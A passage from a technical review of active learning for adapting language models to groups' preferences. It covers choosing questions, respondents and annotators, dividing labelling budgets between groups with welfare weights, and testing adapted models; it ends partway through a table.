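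A developer can't rely on a model's uncertainty to find the comparisons that people disagree about. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 29 models and found that the uncertainty estimates used in active learning don't necessarily match the disagreement between human raters.

The remedy is to store each rater's group with the label and let the reward model use it. In the example with equal groups, the model can then learn that the probability is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and the learner can stop requesting labels for the pair once both estimates are precise. An ensemble can still measure the model's uncertainty about each group.

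The information-gain formula also works with the two groups in place of the two ensemble members. The result is again 0.53 bits, but it now measures how much one answer reveals about which group a person belongs to. Ensemble members should disagree less as labels accumulate, but the groups continue to disagree, so the comparison stays useful for assigning new people to a group.

If the groups are unknown, one label per person can't distinguish the two groups above from people with no preference, because both would produce the same data. The developer can distinguish them by asking some people the same question twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Members of the two groups would repeat their choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but people with no preference would do so only half the time.

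When labels identify the annotator or the annotator's group, an active learning method can select both the comparisons to label and who labels them. Gruber and colleagues add the choice of annotator to the active learning loop as a separate step.

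## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask in a new group

The selection rules above use hundreds or thousands of labels to train a shared model. When a new person or group arrives, that model already exists, and the developer only has to learn the newcomer's preferences. Five or ten well-chosen questions may be enough. For a group, the developer also has to choose which members to ask and what to assume about the others.

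### Choosing comparisons for one person

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which gives each person a weight on each of a few shared base reward functions, much as LoRe does. Unlike in LoRe, the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. PReF learns the base functions from people who judged the same pairs of responses, then fits a newcomer's weights to their choices.

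PReF shows a new user the pair of responses whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain. It measures that uncertainty much as Das and colleagues' rule does, but uses only the user's earlier answers. It calculates which difference between responses would be most informative and steers a language model to write a pair with that difference, rather than searching a stored pool.

In a test with simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Another test compared PReF with VPL and PAL on simulated users who each had two traits, such as wanting short or formal answers. After five answers from a new user, PReF and VPL had similar win rates over the unpersonalised model, at 77% and 78%. After 20 answers, the win rates were 85% for PReF, 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL.

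Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons and then judged 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default answer and a version rewritten to suit the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from simulated users. However, the study didn't test answers rewritten for someone else, so part of the gain could come from rewriting rather than personalisation. It also didn't compare chosen questions with random ones, so the evidence that choosing questions reduces the number needed comes only from simulations.

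PReF needs many people to judge the same responses, but PRISM's participants mostly saw different ones. The researchers therefore had a language model add about 50 simulated judgements per prompt. Community Alignment, which came out later, has overlapping judgements from real people for some of its prompts.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for reducing each user to a single set of weights. PReF uses its uncertainty about those weights to choose questions, but it scores responses with only its best estimate, which can still be far off after three or four answers.

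### Asking about preferences directly

A developer can also ask people what they want, for example how much they like a conversational tone. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPE. CAPE first uses other users' complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. The main version is a linear regression with only about 12,000 parameters.

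CAPE keeps a probability distribution over a latent vector that summarises a newcomer's tastes. It can choose the question with the highest expected information gain about that vector. This differs from asking about the most uncertain preference, which may be unrelated to all the others. CAPE updates the distribution using Bayes' rule after each answer. After five questions, it predicts the person's preferences on all 15 criteria, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer to fit them.

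In one example, two simulated users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. One strongly wants it, so CAPE next asks about humour. The other strongly dislikes it, so CAPE next asks about formal definitions.

The researchers tested CAPE on problems in four subjects, using simulated users. They scored each answer on a scale where an answer written with no information about the user gets 0 and one written with the user's full profile gets 100.

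| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning by 12 points, but reinforcement learning was a weak baseline, since in three of the four subjects it also did worse than assuming that everyone is average. Asking five questions improved on that assumption by only about five points. Little of this gain came from the choice of questions, since five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned links between preferences, the results stayed near the population average no matter how many questions they asked. A developer with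 complete profiles from earlier users should therefore model those links before working on a sophisticated rule for choosing questions.

The simulated users also answered consistently, whereas real people may not know how they feel about "formal definitions" until they see some. Comparisons avoid that problem, but each takes longer to answer.

### Finding the best answer to one request

UserAlign, by Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, has a narrower goal. It doesn't try to learn what someone likes in general, only which response they would like best from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images written for one request. Like PReF, it scores a response as a weighted sum of features, here taken from an embedding. It keeps track of every set of weights that could still be right and repeats four steps:

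1. Find response A, which scores highest under the current best estimate of the weights.
2. Find response B, which could beat A by the largest margin under any weights that are still possible.
3. If that margin is below a chosen threshold, stop and give the user A.
4. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between A and B, and update the possible weights.

The method's first version allows for noisy choices and comes with a proof that the final answer is probably close to the best in the pool, but it rules out weights too slowly to be practical. The main version assumes that people never contradict their own preferences, so each choice eliminates all the weights inconsistent with it. Suppose the features are how spicy and how vegetarian a dish is. If someone picks the spicier of two equally vegetarian dishes, the method discards every set of weights in which spice counts against a dish.

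Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign with 960 people. Some chose according to their own taste and others played a persona. The table shows how often participants preferred the final choice to the model's default answer.

| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
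| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Food, persona | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, persona | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about three or four points, so the small differences when people chose images by their own taste could be due to chance. The gains were larger when people played a persona, perhaps because a short description leads to more consistent choices than real taste. For food, a response drawn at random from the pool beat the default only 44% of the time. Five random comparisons raised this to 73%, and choosing the comparisons well added another six points, so most of the gain came from asking any questions, as with CAPE.

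UserAlign starts over with each request, so it makes sense only when a single answer is worth making ten comparisons for. It also works poorly for a group whose members disagree. If one member picks a spicy dish and the next picks a mild one, no weights fit both choices. The method then uses its best estimate, which averages over the two members, as PReF and CAPE would.

### Asking a few members and predicting the rest

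To avoid that average, a developer can keep a separate record for each member and use some members' answers to predict the others'. *Whom to Query for What* does this by extending a method for individuals that Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*. They train a language model on many people's answers to past questions, in random order, so that it learns to predict each answer from the ones before it. They treat uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about that person's future answers, rather than representing the person's opinions with a latent vector, and choose questions that should reduce this uncertainty.

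Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, add a choice of respondents. Their goal is to predict every member's answers to a set of target questions that nobody in the group has answered. Before the new group arrives, they train two models on people from elsewhere:

- A language model learns to predict a person's next answer from their earlier answers and background, as in the method for individuals.
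- A graph neural network learns how people, attributes and answers are connected. Each person, each attribute (such as "aged 18 to 29") and each answer option is a node, and links join people to their attributes and to the answers they chose. During training, the researchers hide some of the links between people and answers, and the network learns to predict them.

The network computes an embedding for each node by repeatedly combining information from the nodes linked to it. The probability that person v chooses option c is

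P(c | v) = exp(h_v · h_c / τ) / Σ exp(h_v · h_c′ / τ), summed over all options c′ for that question

where h is a node's embedding and τ is a learned number that controls how confident the predictions are. People with similar backgrounds and answers get similar embeddings, so the network expects them to choose similar options.

The method then works through the new group in rounds:

1. For each candidate question, the language model simulates every member's answer and estimates how much it would reduce uncertainty about that member's target answers. The method adds up these reductions and picks the question with the largest total.
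2. It sorts the members' embeddings into as many clusters as there are people to ask, and picks the person at the centre of each cluster.
3. Those people answer the question, and the method links them to their answers in the graph.
4. The network updates the embeddings and predicts the answers of everyone who wasn't asked.
5. Both real and predicted answers go into the members' histories, and the next round begins.

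Suppose the group has 200 members. Asking all of them four questions would require 800 answers. If only 10% of members answer each question, the developer pays for 80 answers and the network predicts the other 720. But the respondents can change each round, so the developer may have to contact as many as 80 people. The method also needs background information about all 200 members.

Adding up the reductions in uncertainty about each member favours questions that reveal a little about everyone. A question that reveals 0.2 bits about each of 200 members scores 40, while one that reveals a full bit about each member of a minority of 20, and nothing about anyone else, scores only 20. A developer who cares about that minority could give its members more weight in the sum.

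Ding and colleagues prove that picking the best question one round at a time gathers at least a fixed fraction of the information that the best possible plan would. The proof assumes that each new answer adds less information than the one before, that no question is informative only about a tiny part of the group, and that the method picks the most informative respondents. In practice, clustering replaces this last step and takes less computation. In experiments, planning several rounds ahead took much more computation and barely changed overall accuracy.

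### How much the group method saves

The researchers tested the method on three US datasets: the 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES), OpinionQA, and Twin-2K, a survey of economic preferences and behaviour. They trained the models on people in the South and tested them on people in the West. Each trial had 20 candidate questions and five target questions, and 10%, 30% or 50% of the group answered in each round.

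The method was more accurate than all three baselines on every dataset and at every budget. On CES with a 10% budget, its relative gain over the best baseline was 17.1% after one round and 12.6% after four. All three baselines used the trained language model without the graph network. One picked questions at random, one picked them by expected information gain, and one also had the language model fill in missing answers.

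Filling in answers with the language model alone didn't reliably help. At low budgets, its predictions often became more overconfident with each round. This is probably because the language model predicts each person separately. If it predicts that someone supports a policy and then uses that prediction as a real answer, its confidence rises without any new information. The graph network, by contrast, can use the real answers of similar people.

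The table gives accuracy on the CES target questions after four rounds for each type of respondent, which shows where the gains come from. The hardest 10% are the people for whom the model's predictions improve most when it is given their own answers.

| Share asked per round | How respondents were chosen | Everyone | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody asked | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| 30% | At random | 78.4% | 64.1% |
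| 30% | By clustering | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| 50% | At random | 79.3% | 71.4% |
| 50% | By clustering | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| 100% | Everyone asked | 80.6% | 86.1% |

The method was already right 76% of the time without any answers from the West, and asking everyone added less than five points. At this level of accuracy, a 12.6% relative gain over the baselines is between eight and nine points. Most of that gain must therefore come from the graph network and what it learned in the South, rather than from choosing the right people to ask. In the ablations, too, choosing questions by information gain consistently beat choosing them at random, but turning on the graph network's predictions helped much more.

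Choosing respondents by clustering instead of at random added less than one point overall. For people whom the network predicted badly, it added four points at the 30% budget and almost seven at the 50% budget. A developer who wants only the group's overall opinion could therefore ask random members and lose little, but clustering is more useful for avoiding misjudgments of unusual members.

The starting accuracy of 76% may also overstate how well the method works. The network's inputs included each person's party and ideology, which predict many policy views by themselves, and Southerners had already answered all the questions. None of the baselines simply predicted that each Westerner would give the most common answer among Southerners of the same party. The method still outperformed the baselines in the Midwest and with a much smaller language model, but its accuracy in another country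 or on questions new to the graph is unknown.

*Whom to Query for What* predicts survey answers but doesn't train a policy or score free-text responses. A developer could convert the predictions into answer shares and give them to GPO as context examples, but any errors in the graph network's predictions would carry over to GPO.

### Choosing who labels each item

The same choice arises when people label items for a shared model. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, first select a text and then select one person to label it. They tested three rules for selecting the person:

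- Label minority picks whoever has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
- Semantic diversity picks the person whose earlier texts were least like the new one.
- Representation diversity picks the person whose labelling history is least like those of the other available annotators.

The clearest reduction in labels was on DICES, a dataset in which 172 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe, with about 73 labels per conversation. Choosing annotators by semantic diversity and conversations by uncertainty used 38.2% fewer labels than training on the full dataset. Choosing annotators at random used 36.8% fewer, so almost all the reduction came from collecting one label at a time. Standard active learning, which collected all the labels for each selected conversation, used only 0.1% fewer.

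The rules differed more in how well they served people with unusual views. For the worst-predicted 10% of annotators, representation diversity reduced the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between predictions and labels to 0.37, compared with 0.45 for random selection. But the divergence from the overall distribution of labels rose from 0.10 to 0.14. Because the rule repeatedly selected unusual annotators, the population looked more divided than it was. Towards the end of training, only 17% of conversations had about the right amount of disagreement in the collected labels, compared with 64% under random selection. A developer who uses such a rule should correct for this bias before estimating what share of a group holds each view.

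On two other datasets, choosing the annotator made little difference because each text had only three or four labels, leaving few annotators to choose from. All these experiments reused labels that people had already given.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the rater together. They assume that everyone shares the same reward function but that some people judge more reliably than others, depending on the topic. As in Brodkey and colleagues' formula, a person with reliability β chooses response A over B with probability σ(β × reward gap).

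One way to choose both the comparison and the rater is to extend D-optimal design. A label adds p(1 − p)β² zzᵀ to the information matrix, where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response, β is the rater's reliability, and z is the difference between the two responses' features. The label's value therefore depends on who gives it, and the learner picks the comparison and rater that most increase the matrix's determinant.

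The best rater to ask depends on the reward gap between the two responses, and it isn't always the most reliable one. When the gap is 0.5, the factor p(1 − p)β² is 0.24 for a rater with β = 1 and 0.79 for one with β = 2, so the more reliable rater is more informative. When the gap is 2, the factors are 0.10 and 0.07, and the less reliable rater is more informative. The more reliable rater would almost certainly choose the better response, so we would learn little from that choice about the size of the gap.

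Liu and colleagues tested the method on PRISM with a budget of 5,000 labels, after sorting the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics. They used each trained reward model to pick one of the two to four responses to a prompt. People's ratings of the picked responses averaged 69.7 on PRISM's 100-point scale when the method chose both the raters and the comparisons, and 68.7 when both were random. Choosing only the raters gave 69.3, and choosing only the comparisons gave 68.4, slightly worse than random. The method needs earlier labels to estimate each group's reliability.

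This approach is risky for group adaptation because it treats every difference between people as a difference in reliability. Suppose a minority consistently prefers the opposite of what the majority prefers on some topic. Since β can't be negative, the best-fitting β for these people is close to zero, as if they chose at random. Their labels then appear to carry no information, and the learner stops asking them. Before using the method, a developer should check whether low reliability in a group reflects careless answers or different preferences. Asking some people the same question twice, as described earlier, would help tell the two apart.

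### Choosing context examples for a group

These rules seem well suited to GPO, since a new group answers only 15 or 20 questions. But Zhao and colleagues drew those questions at random, and Ryan and colleagues gave the module all the context preferences they had for each user. No published study appears to have chosen GPO's context examples actively. The closest work is the active variant of VPL, which Poddar and colleagues tested only in simulated control tasks. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (2024) trains a similar transformer on preference data sorted by group, so active selection could apply there too.

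A developer could build an active version of GPO from existing parts. GPO's module would need to output a standard deviation with each prediction, as in Nguyen and Grover's original design. For each candidate question, the developer would draw some plausible answer shares from the module's prediction, add them to the context, and measure how much the uncertainty about the remaining questions falls. The group's members would then answer the question that reduces this uncertainty most on average.

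GPO's meta-training uses randomly chosen context examples, so an actively chosen set may be unlike anything in the module's training. Including actively chosen sets in meta-training might fix this. The standard deviations may also be unreliable when the module is trained on few groups.

A simpler alternative is to rank the questions by how much the known groups' answers differ and ask every new group the same top 15, leaving out near-duplicates. This requires no uncertainty estimates and takes almost no compute. An adaptive rule would be worth the extra work only if it beat both that fixed list and a random selection.

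## Dividing a labelling budget between groups

A developer who trains one model on several groups' preferences has to split the query budget between them. Language models can supply most of the labels cheaply by using a user's profile to predict which of two responses that user would pick, but they predict some people's choices better than others'. If the developer uses AI labels wherever human labels are missing, the training data will be accurate mainly for people whose choices are easy to predict and those whose preferences have human labels.

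### Mixing human and AI labels

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) sends each comparison to either a person or a language model for labelling. It predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. Ding, Gao and colleagues note in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) that its experiments covered reward models and best-of-n sampling but not policy training. Choosing labellers to produce the best reward model also doesn't determine whose preferences the human labels should describe more accurately.

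Ding and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Whom to Query for What*, make that choice explicit with a method called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA). It gives each persona a utility, which measures how accurately the training data represents that persona's preferences. For a persona with M comparisons,

U = 1 − (1/M) × Σ (p − Y)², summed over the comparisons without a human label

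Here p is the AI's predicted probability that the persona picks the first response, and Y is 1 if the persona picks it and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.8, the loss is 0.04 when the persona picks the first response and 0.64 when it doesn't. A comparison with a human label has no loss. Predicting 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.25 per comparison, so a persona the AI knows nothing about still has a utility of 0.75.

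### Weighing one person's gain against another's

WAPA combines the utilities into a single welfare score:

J = Σ w × (U + ε)^ρ / ρ, summed over all personas

The developer sets a higher group weight w for personas they want to favour. The inequality parameter ρ can be 1 or lower, and at ρ = 0 a logarithm replaces the power. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the same improvement counts equally for every persona, so the method maximises average utility. At lower values of ρ, an improvement counts more if the persona's utility is low. The shift ε is a small positive number that keeps the formula defined when utility is zero.

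The value of one more human label is then approximately

expected gain in utility × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Suppose ε is 0.5, ρ is −5, and two personas have equal weights and utilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The last factor is 1.4⁻⁶ = 0.133 for the first and 1.2⁻⁶ = 0.335 for the second. A label for the second persona therefore counts about 2.5 times as much per unit of expected gain. If the developer doubles the first persona's weight, the ratio falls to about 1.26, so the second persona still takes priority when the expected gains are equal.

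The shift ε also affects this trade-off. The original ratio would be 3.8 with ε = 0.1 and 1.9 with ε = 1. By choosing ε, a developer decides how much inequality matters, even if they give the choice little thought.

### Estimating the gain before asking anyone

Nobody knows how wrong an AI label is until a person answers. WAPA estimates the error by asking several stronger models, the reference models, to predict the same choice. If their average prediction is μ, the expected squared error of the original prediction p is

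s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p² = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term on the right measures how far the original model is from the reference models, and the second measures how uncertain the reference models are. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.4, s is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. If both are 0.9, s is 0.09. Dividing s by M gives the expected gain in the persona's utility.

The method then works through the budget:

1. Estimate every persona's current utility from the scores s.
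2. Choose the comparison whose label would raise estimated welfare the most.
3. Raise that persona's estimated utility as if the label had arrived.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then send all the chosen comparisons to people.

Ding and colleagues prove that choosing one label at a time, always taking the one with the largest remaining gain, gives the best possible set in this setting, although choosing one at a time often gives a worse result than planning the whole set together. Each label changes only one persona's utility, and that persona's labels become less valuable as the method works down from the highest score, so the chosen labels have the largest gains overall.

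The proof applies to estimated welfare when the predictions are fixed. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, that a policy trained on the labels will serve people better, or that the rule stays optimal if the developer retrains between batches.

The estimates are least reliable for people about whom all the models make the same wrong predictions. Suppose the original model and the reference models all give a 0.9 chance that someone will pick response A, but the true chance is 0.1. The estimated error is 0.09, while the real error is 0.73. WAPA would classify this person as well represented and allocate its labels elsewhere. A minority that language models stereotype could therefore receive too few labels, so a developer should set aside some randomly chosen labels from every group to check the estimates.

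### Better labels at the same budget

The main experiments used four sets of personas from Roleplay, invented users that Singh and colleagues used to train FSPO. Each set had 67 to 77 personas, with about 615 comparisons per persona. The original model was Qwen3-4B, and the reference models were Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The budget covered 20% of the comparisons, or about 120 labels per persona, which is far more than a new user has to provide for any few-shot method.

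The experiments used Roleplay's model-generated choices as the ground truth, so the results measure how well the method recovers the preferences that one model generated for invented people.

With utility multiplied by 100, the AI labels alone scored 81 to 82 on average. The worst-represented tenth of personas scored 77 to 78, barely above the 75 for knowing nothing. Adding random labels brought the average to about 85, and WAPA brought it to about 90. With ρ = −5 and double weight for a chosen group, its average beat the alternatives by these margins:

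- 2.9 to 3.1 points over choosing comparisons on which the reference models disagree
- 3.2 to 3.4 points over BAL-PM, the rule that combines information gain with varied prompts
- 3.3 to 3.5 points over choosing the comparisons with the highest entropy
- 4.5 to 4.7 points over random selection
- 7.3 to 7.5 points over Active Preference Learning, the large-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which did worse than random selection here

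Most of WAPA's lead in average utility comes from checking a weak model's predictions against those of strong models. Ranking comparisons only by the gap between the original and reference predictions gave almost the same average. A developer who has already paid for the reference predictions could use them as the AI labels. This scored about 85 without any human labels, roughly the same as adding 20% randomly selected labels to the weak model's predictions. Using the reference predictions for the unlabelled comparisons as well reduced WAPA's lead over the best of random selection, entropy and reference disagreement to between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

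Ding and colleagues also tested the selection step on real survey answers from four US regions of OpinionQA. With equal weights and ρ = 1, WAPA raised average utility from 42–44 to 58–60, about 3.5 points above the next best method. But these questions had three to five options, so uniform guesses would score 60–67 on this measure. The original model's predictions were so poor that replacing them with uniform guesses would have raised utility more than collecting a fifth of the labels did.

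### What remained after policy training

To test whether better training data improved the policy, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on the four Roleplay sets, using the AI's probabilities wherever a comparison had no label. They compared each policy with two others, one trained only on AI labels and one only on the dataset's true labels. The table shows how much of the gap between those two policies each method closed, and how far WAPA was ahead. The ranges cover new comparisons for the same personas and comparisons for new personas.

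| How the 20% was chosen | Share of the average gap closed | WAPA's lead, average persona | WAPA's lead, worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Preference Learning | 19–27% | 0.8–1.1 points | 1.2–2.2 points |
| At random | 36–43% | 0.5–0.8 points | 1.0–1.6 points |
| Entropy | 40–49% | 0.4–0.7 points | 1.1–1.6 points |
| BAL-PM | 50–59% | 0.3–0.5 points | 0.7–1.3 points |
| WAPA | 75–86% | – | – |

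WAPA closed far more of the gap than the other methods, but the gap was only 1.4 to 1.9 points. WAPA's three-point lead in the training data shrank to half a point or less over BAL-PM in the trained policy. The gain for the worst-served tenth is more encouraging, because it was larger and appeared in all four sets.

The share of the gap that WAPA closes also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets, true labels gave scores 6.1 to 6.4 points higher than AI labels did, and WAPA closed only 28% to 33% of that gap. WAPA still had the highest average of the methods that acquired labels, while BAL-PM and Active Preference Learning both scored below random selection.

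These tests measured predictions about fixed pairs of responses. To judge newly written text, 13 people ranked answers from four policies for 96 combinations of persona and prompt, without knowing which policy had produced each answer. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.30 for WAPA, 2.31 for the policy trained on all the true labels, 2.65 for entropy and 2.75 for random selection. The policy trained on all the true labels came first 38% of the time, compared with 27% for WAPA.

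This is weak evidence for WAPA. The researchers picked the cases partly for readability, and the raters judged what would suit an invented persona, not what they liked themselves. Only 20 cases had more than one rater, and on those the raters agreed on the better of two answers 48% of the time, no more than chance. The researchers did not include BAL-PM, the strongest rival. The policies also came from the version with equal weights and ρ = 1, so the rankings don't show whether favouring a group or the worst served improves the answers people read.

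### Priorities that disappeared in training

Before training, the welfare settings clearly affected who received the labels. At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the personas gave that group more than a third of all the labels and raised its utility by 9 to 10 points, but lowered average utility and the utility of the worst-served tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced those losses, because each label the group received lowered the value of giving it another.

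On its own, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, partly because the personas' starting utilities were close together. For utilities of 0.82 and 0.77, which are close to the starting values for the average and the worst tenth, the priority factor is only about 1.26. Doubling a weight gives a much larger factor of two. A label with a higher expected gain can easily outweigh a factor of 1.26.

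Favouring the personas who look worst off at the start didn't solve this either. When Ding and colleagues gave double weight to the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated utility and set ρ to −5, that group scored more than three points higher than it did with equal weights and ρ = 1. But the tenth who were worst off at the end did slightly worse, because that group now included other personas.

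Almost none of these differences remained after policy training. Across four combinations of settings on two Roleplay sets, no measure of utility for the training personas moved by more than 0.13 points. At ρ = 1, doubling the favoured group's weight even lowered that group's utility by about 0.1 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A likely reason is that all the personas share one policy, so a label from one persona also changes the predictions for the others, as the gains for new personas suggest. A random tenth of the personas also has no distinctive shared preference for the policy to learn. Labels for a real group with unusual shared preferences might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that with this method.

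Improving the AI labels helped the worst served more than changing the priorities did. Ding and colleagues smoothed each AI label using predictions for similar personas on the same prompt, which reduced squared error by 11% to 12%. After training, average utility hardly changed, but the worst-served tenth gained 0.25 to 0.58 points.

### Equal labels, equal outcomes or priority to the worst served

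The problem of dividing a data budget is older than preference training. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four imaginary countries. The budget is 1,000, and a label costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. The model's performance in each country is the square root of the number of useful labels for that country. A country's own label counts as one useful label, except in country 2, where it counts as half. A label from another country counts as 0.3.

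| How the budget is divided | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of labels | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to land area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Highest average, with extra weight on country 4 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 30.0 | 21.2 |

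Giving every group the same number of labels is simple. Every group gets an equal say, and anyone can check the count. The rule also works before the developer knows how quickly the model learns each group's preferences, so it makes sense for a first batch. But equal labels can produce unequal gains, as they do for country 2. The highest-average plan takes no labels from country 2 but still serves it better than equal division does, because labels from countries 1 and 4 also improve the model's results for country 2. Country 3 does worse under that plan, falling from 19.5 to 17.3.

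Equal outcomes are a reasonable goal when a gap between groups is itself harmful, for instance if a public service works visibly worse for one community. In *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023) set a maximum gap between two groups and look for the most accurate classifier that stays within it. One version limits the gap in true positive rates. If a classifier approves 80% of the qualified applicants in one group and 70% in the other, the gap is 10 points.

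To keep to such a limit, the developer needs labels from both groups, because the smaller sample determines how precisely they can measure the gap. Camilleri and colleagues therefore combine sampling aimed at informative examples with sampling that draws equally from each group. They also aim for a stricter limit than the real one, to allow for measurement error, and reweight the labels so that the deliberate choice of examples doesn't distort the estimate. The earlier *Fair Active Learning* (Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan, 2020) balances accuracy against fairness when choosing which examples to label. Camilleri and colleagues object that its method doesn't guarantee any particular limit and that its test on income data assumed 2,000 existing labels.

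The main objection to equal outcomes is that a developer can achieve them by making everyone worse off. Cai and colleagues give an example with three groups, whose performances are either 1, 1 and 1 or 2, 3 and 4. The second result is better for every group. But if the score is total performance minus b times the sum of each group's distance from the average, the first result scores 3 and the second scores 9 − 2b, so the first scores higher whenever b is above 3.

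Giving priority to the worst-served groups avoids this. If the score is the sum of the logarithms of the groups' performances, gains for the weakest group count most, but improving every group's performance always raises the score. WAPA's welfare formula has the same property.

Taken to its extreme, this principle means giving every new label to the group with the worst results. The algorithm in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) does almost that. It picks the group whose error could plausibly be highest, given how few examples have been drawn from it, and draws two more, one to train the classifier and one to measure its error. It also returns to any group that has gone too long without a new example. In simulations, a version without this step often settled on the wrong mixture of groups. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst group's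 excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n for n labels, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

On photographs of faces, this method gave higher accuracy for the worst-served ethnic group than equal sampling did. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, whose faces made up only 14% of the available images, so sampling in proportion to the data did particularly badly at first.

The rule wastes labels when the worst-served group has stopped improving. In another simulation, accuracy on one group levelled off at a low value after a few examples, but the algorithm kept requesting labels for that group. Shekhar and colleagues added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. Accuracy on the worst group stayed about the same, and accuracy on the other group rose by 4 points.

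For preference data, the most defensible default is to give every group enough random labels to measure how well the model serves it, then divide the rest according to how much each group is expected to gain from more labels, with extra priority for the worst served. Multiplying the priority by the expected gain, as WAPA does, avoids giving labels to a group that more labels can't help. A developer who can't estimate the gains reliably should give every group the same number of labels.

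### Who should choose the weights

No dataset can show how much one group's gain should count against another's. Ding and colleagues leave the weights to the application. A tutoring assistant built for guided practice, for example, might give more weight to students who like Socratic questions than to those who want brief answers. Unequal weights are reasonable when they follow from a purpose that users have accepted. They are harder to defend for a general assistant, whose developer has a commercial reason to favour the groups that pay most. In that case, people from the affected groups should help set the weights before the developer buys the labels.

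Few people could say whether they want ρ to be −5 or −2. Showing them the consequences would be more useful, for example that doubling the weight of a group with a tenth of the users could give it more than a third of the labels.

Groups could also state a minimum acceptable utility instead of a weight. Ding and colleagues show that maximising the average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget could meet every group's. They prove that if groups don't overlap and the budget can meet all the minimums, some set of weights leads to an allocation that does. Finding those weights in advance is difficult because the proof relies on the true errors of the AI labels.

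An outside auditor can check the developer's allocation afterwards. Cai and colleagues suggest calculating the best score the budget could have achieved under the auditor's priorities, then subtracting the score of the developer's allocation. In the deforestation example, an auditor who weights all countries equally would find that the extra weight on country 4 lowered the score by only about 0.25 points, from 21.4 to 21.2 after rounding. But country 1's performance fell from 25.5 to 20.0, so an audit also has to compare the results for each group.

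## Testing whether the adaptation worked

A model can score higher on a group's preferences without learning anything specific to that group. It may just write better answers or favour opinions that most people share. A useful test separates those gains from real adaptation and checks for damage that the main score doesn't show.

### A test procedure

A developer can test an adapted model in six steps:

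1. State the target before training: which group, how its members were recruited, and whether the model should match the most common answer, the whole distribution or each person's choice.
2. Set aside data that the model never trains on. New questions from familiar groups test one ability and new groups test another, so a few-shot method needs both.
3. Compare the adapted model with a well-trained pooled model and with versions that isolate each part of the method.
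4. Report every group's result, with its sample size and margin of error.
5. Run the same tests of safety, reasoning and general behaviour before and after adaptation.
6. Ask members of the group to judge newly written answers.

Held-out data may not be fully independent of the training data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that two benchmarks may draw on the same survey, so a question held out from one can appear in the other. A model that does well when tested on age and gender separately may still do poorly for young women, so combinations of attributes need their own test.

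For the third step, four versions are enough to separate the main effects:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Pooled model | Baseline with no information about the group |
| Adapted with another group's examples | Shows how much of the gain has nothing to do with this group |
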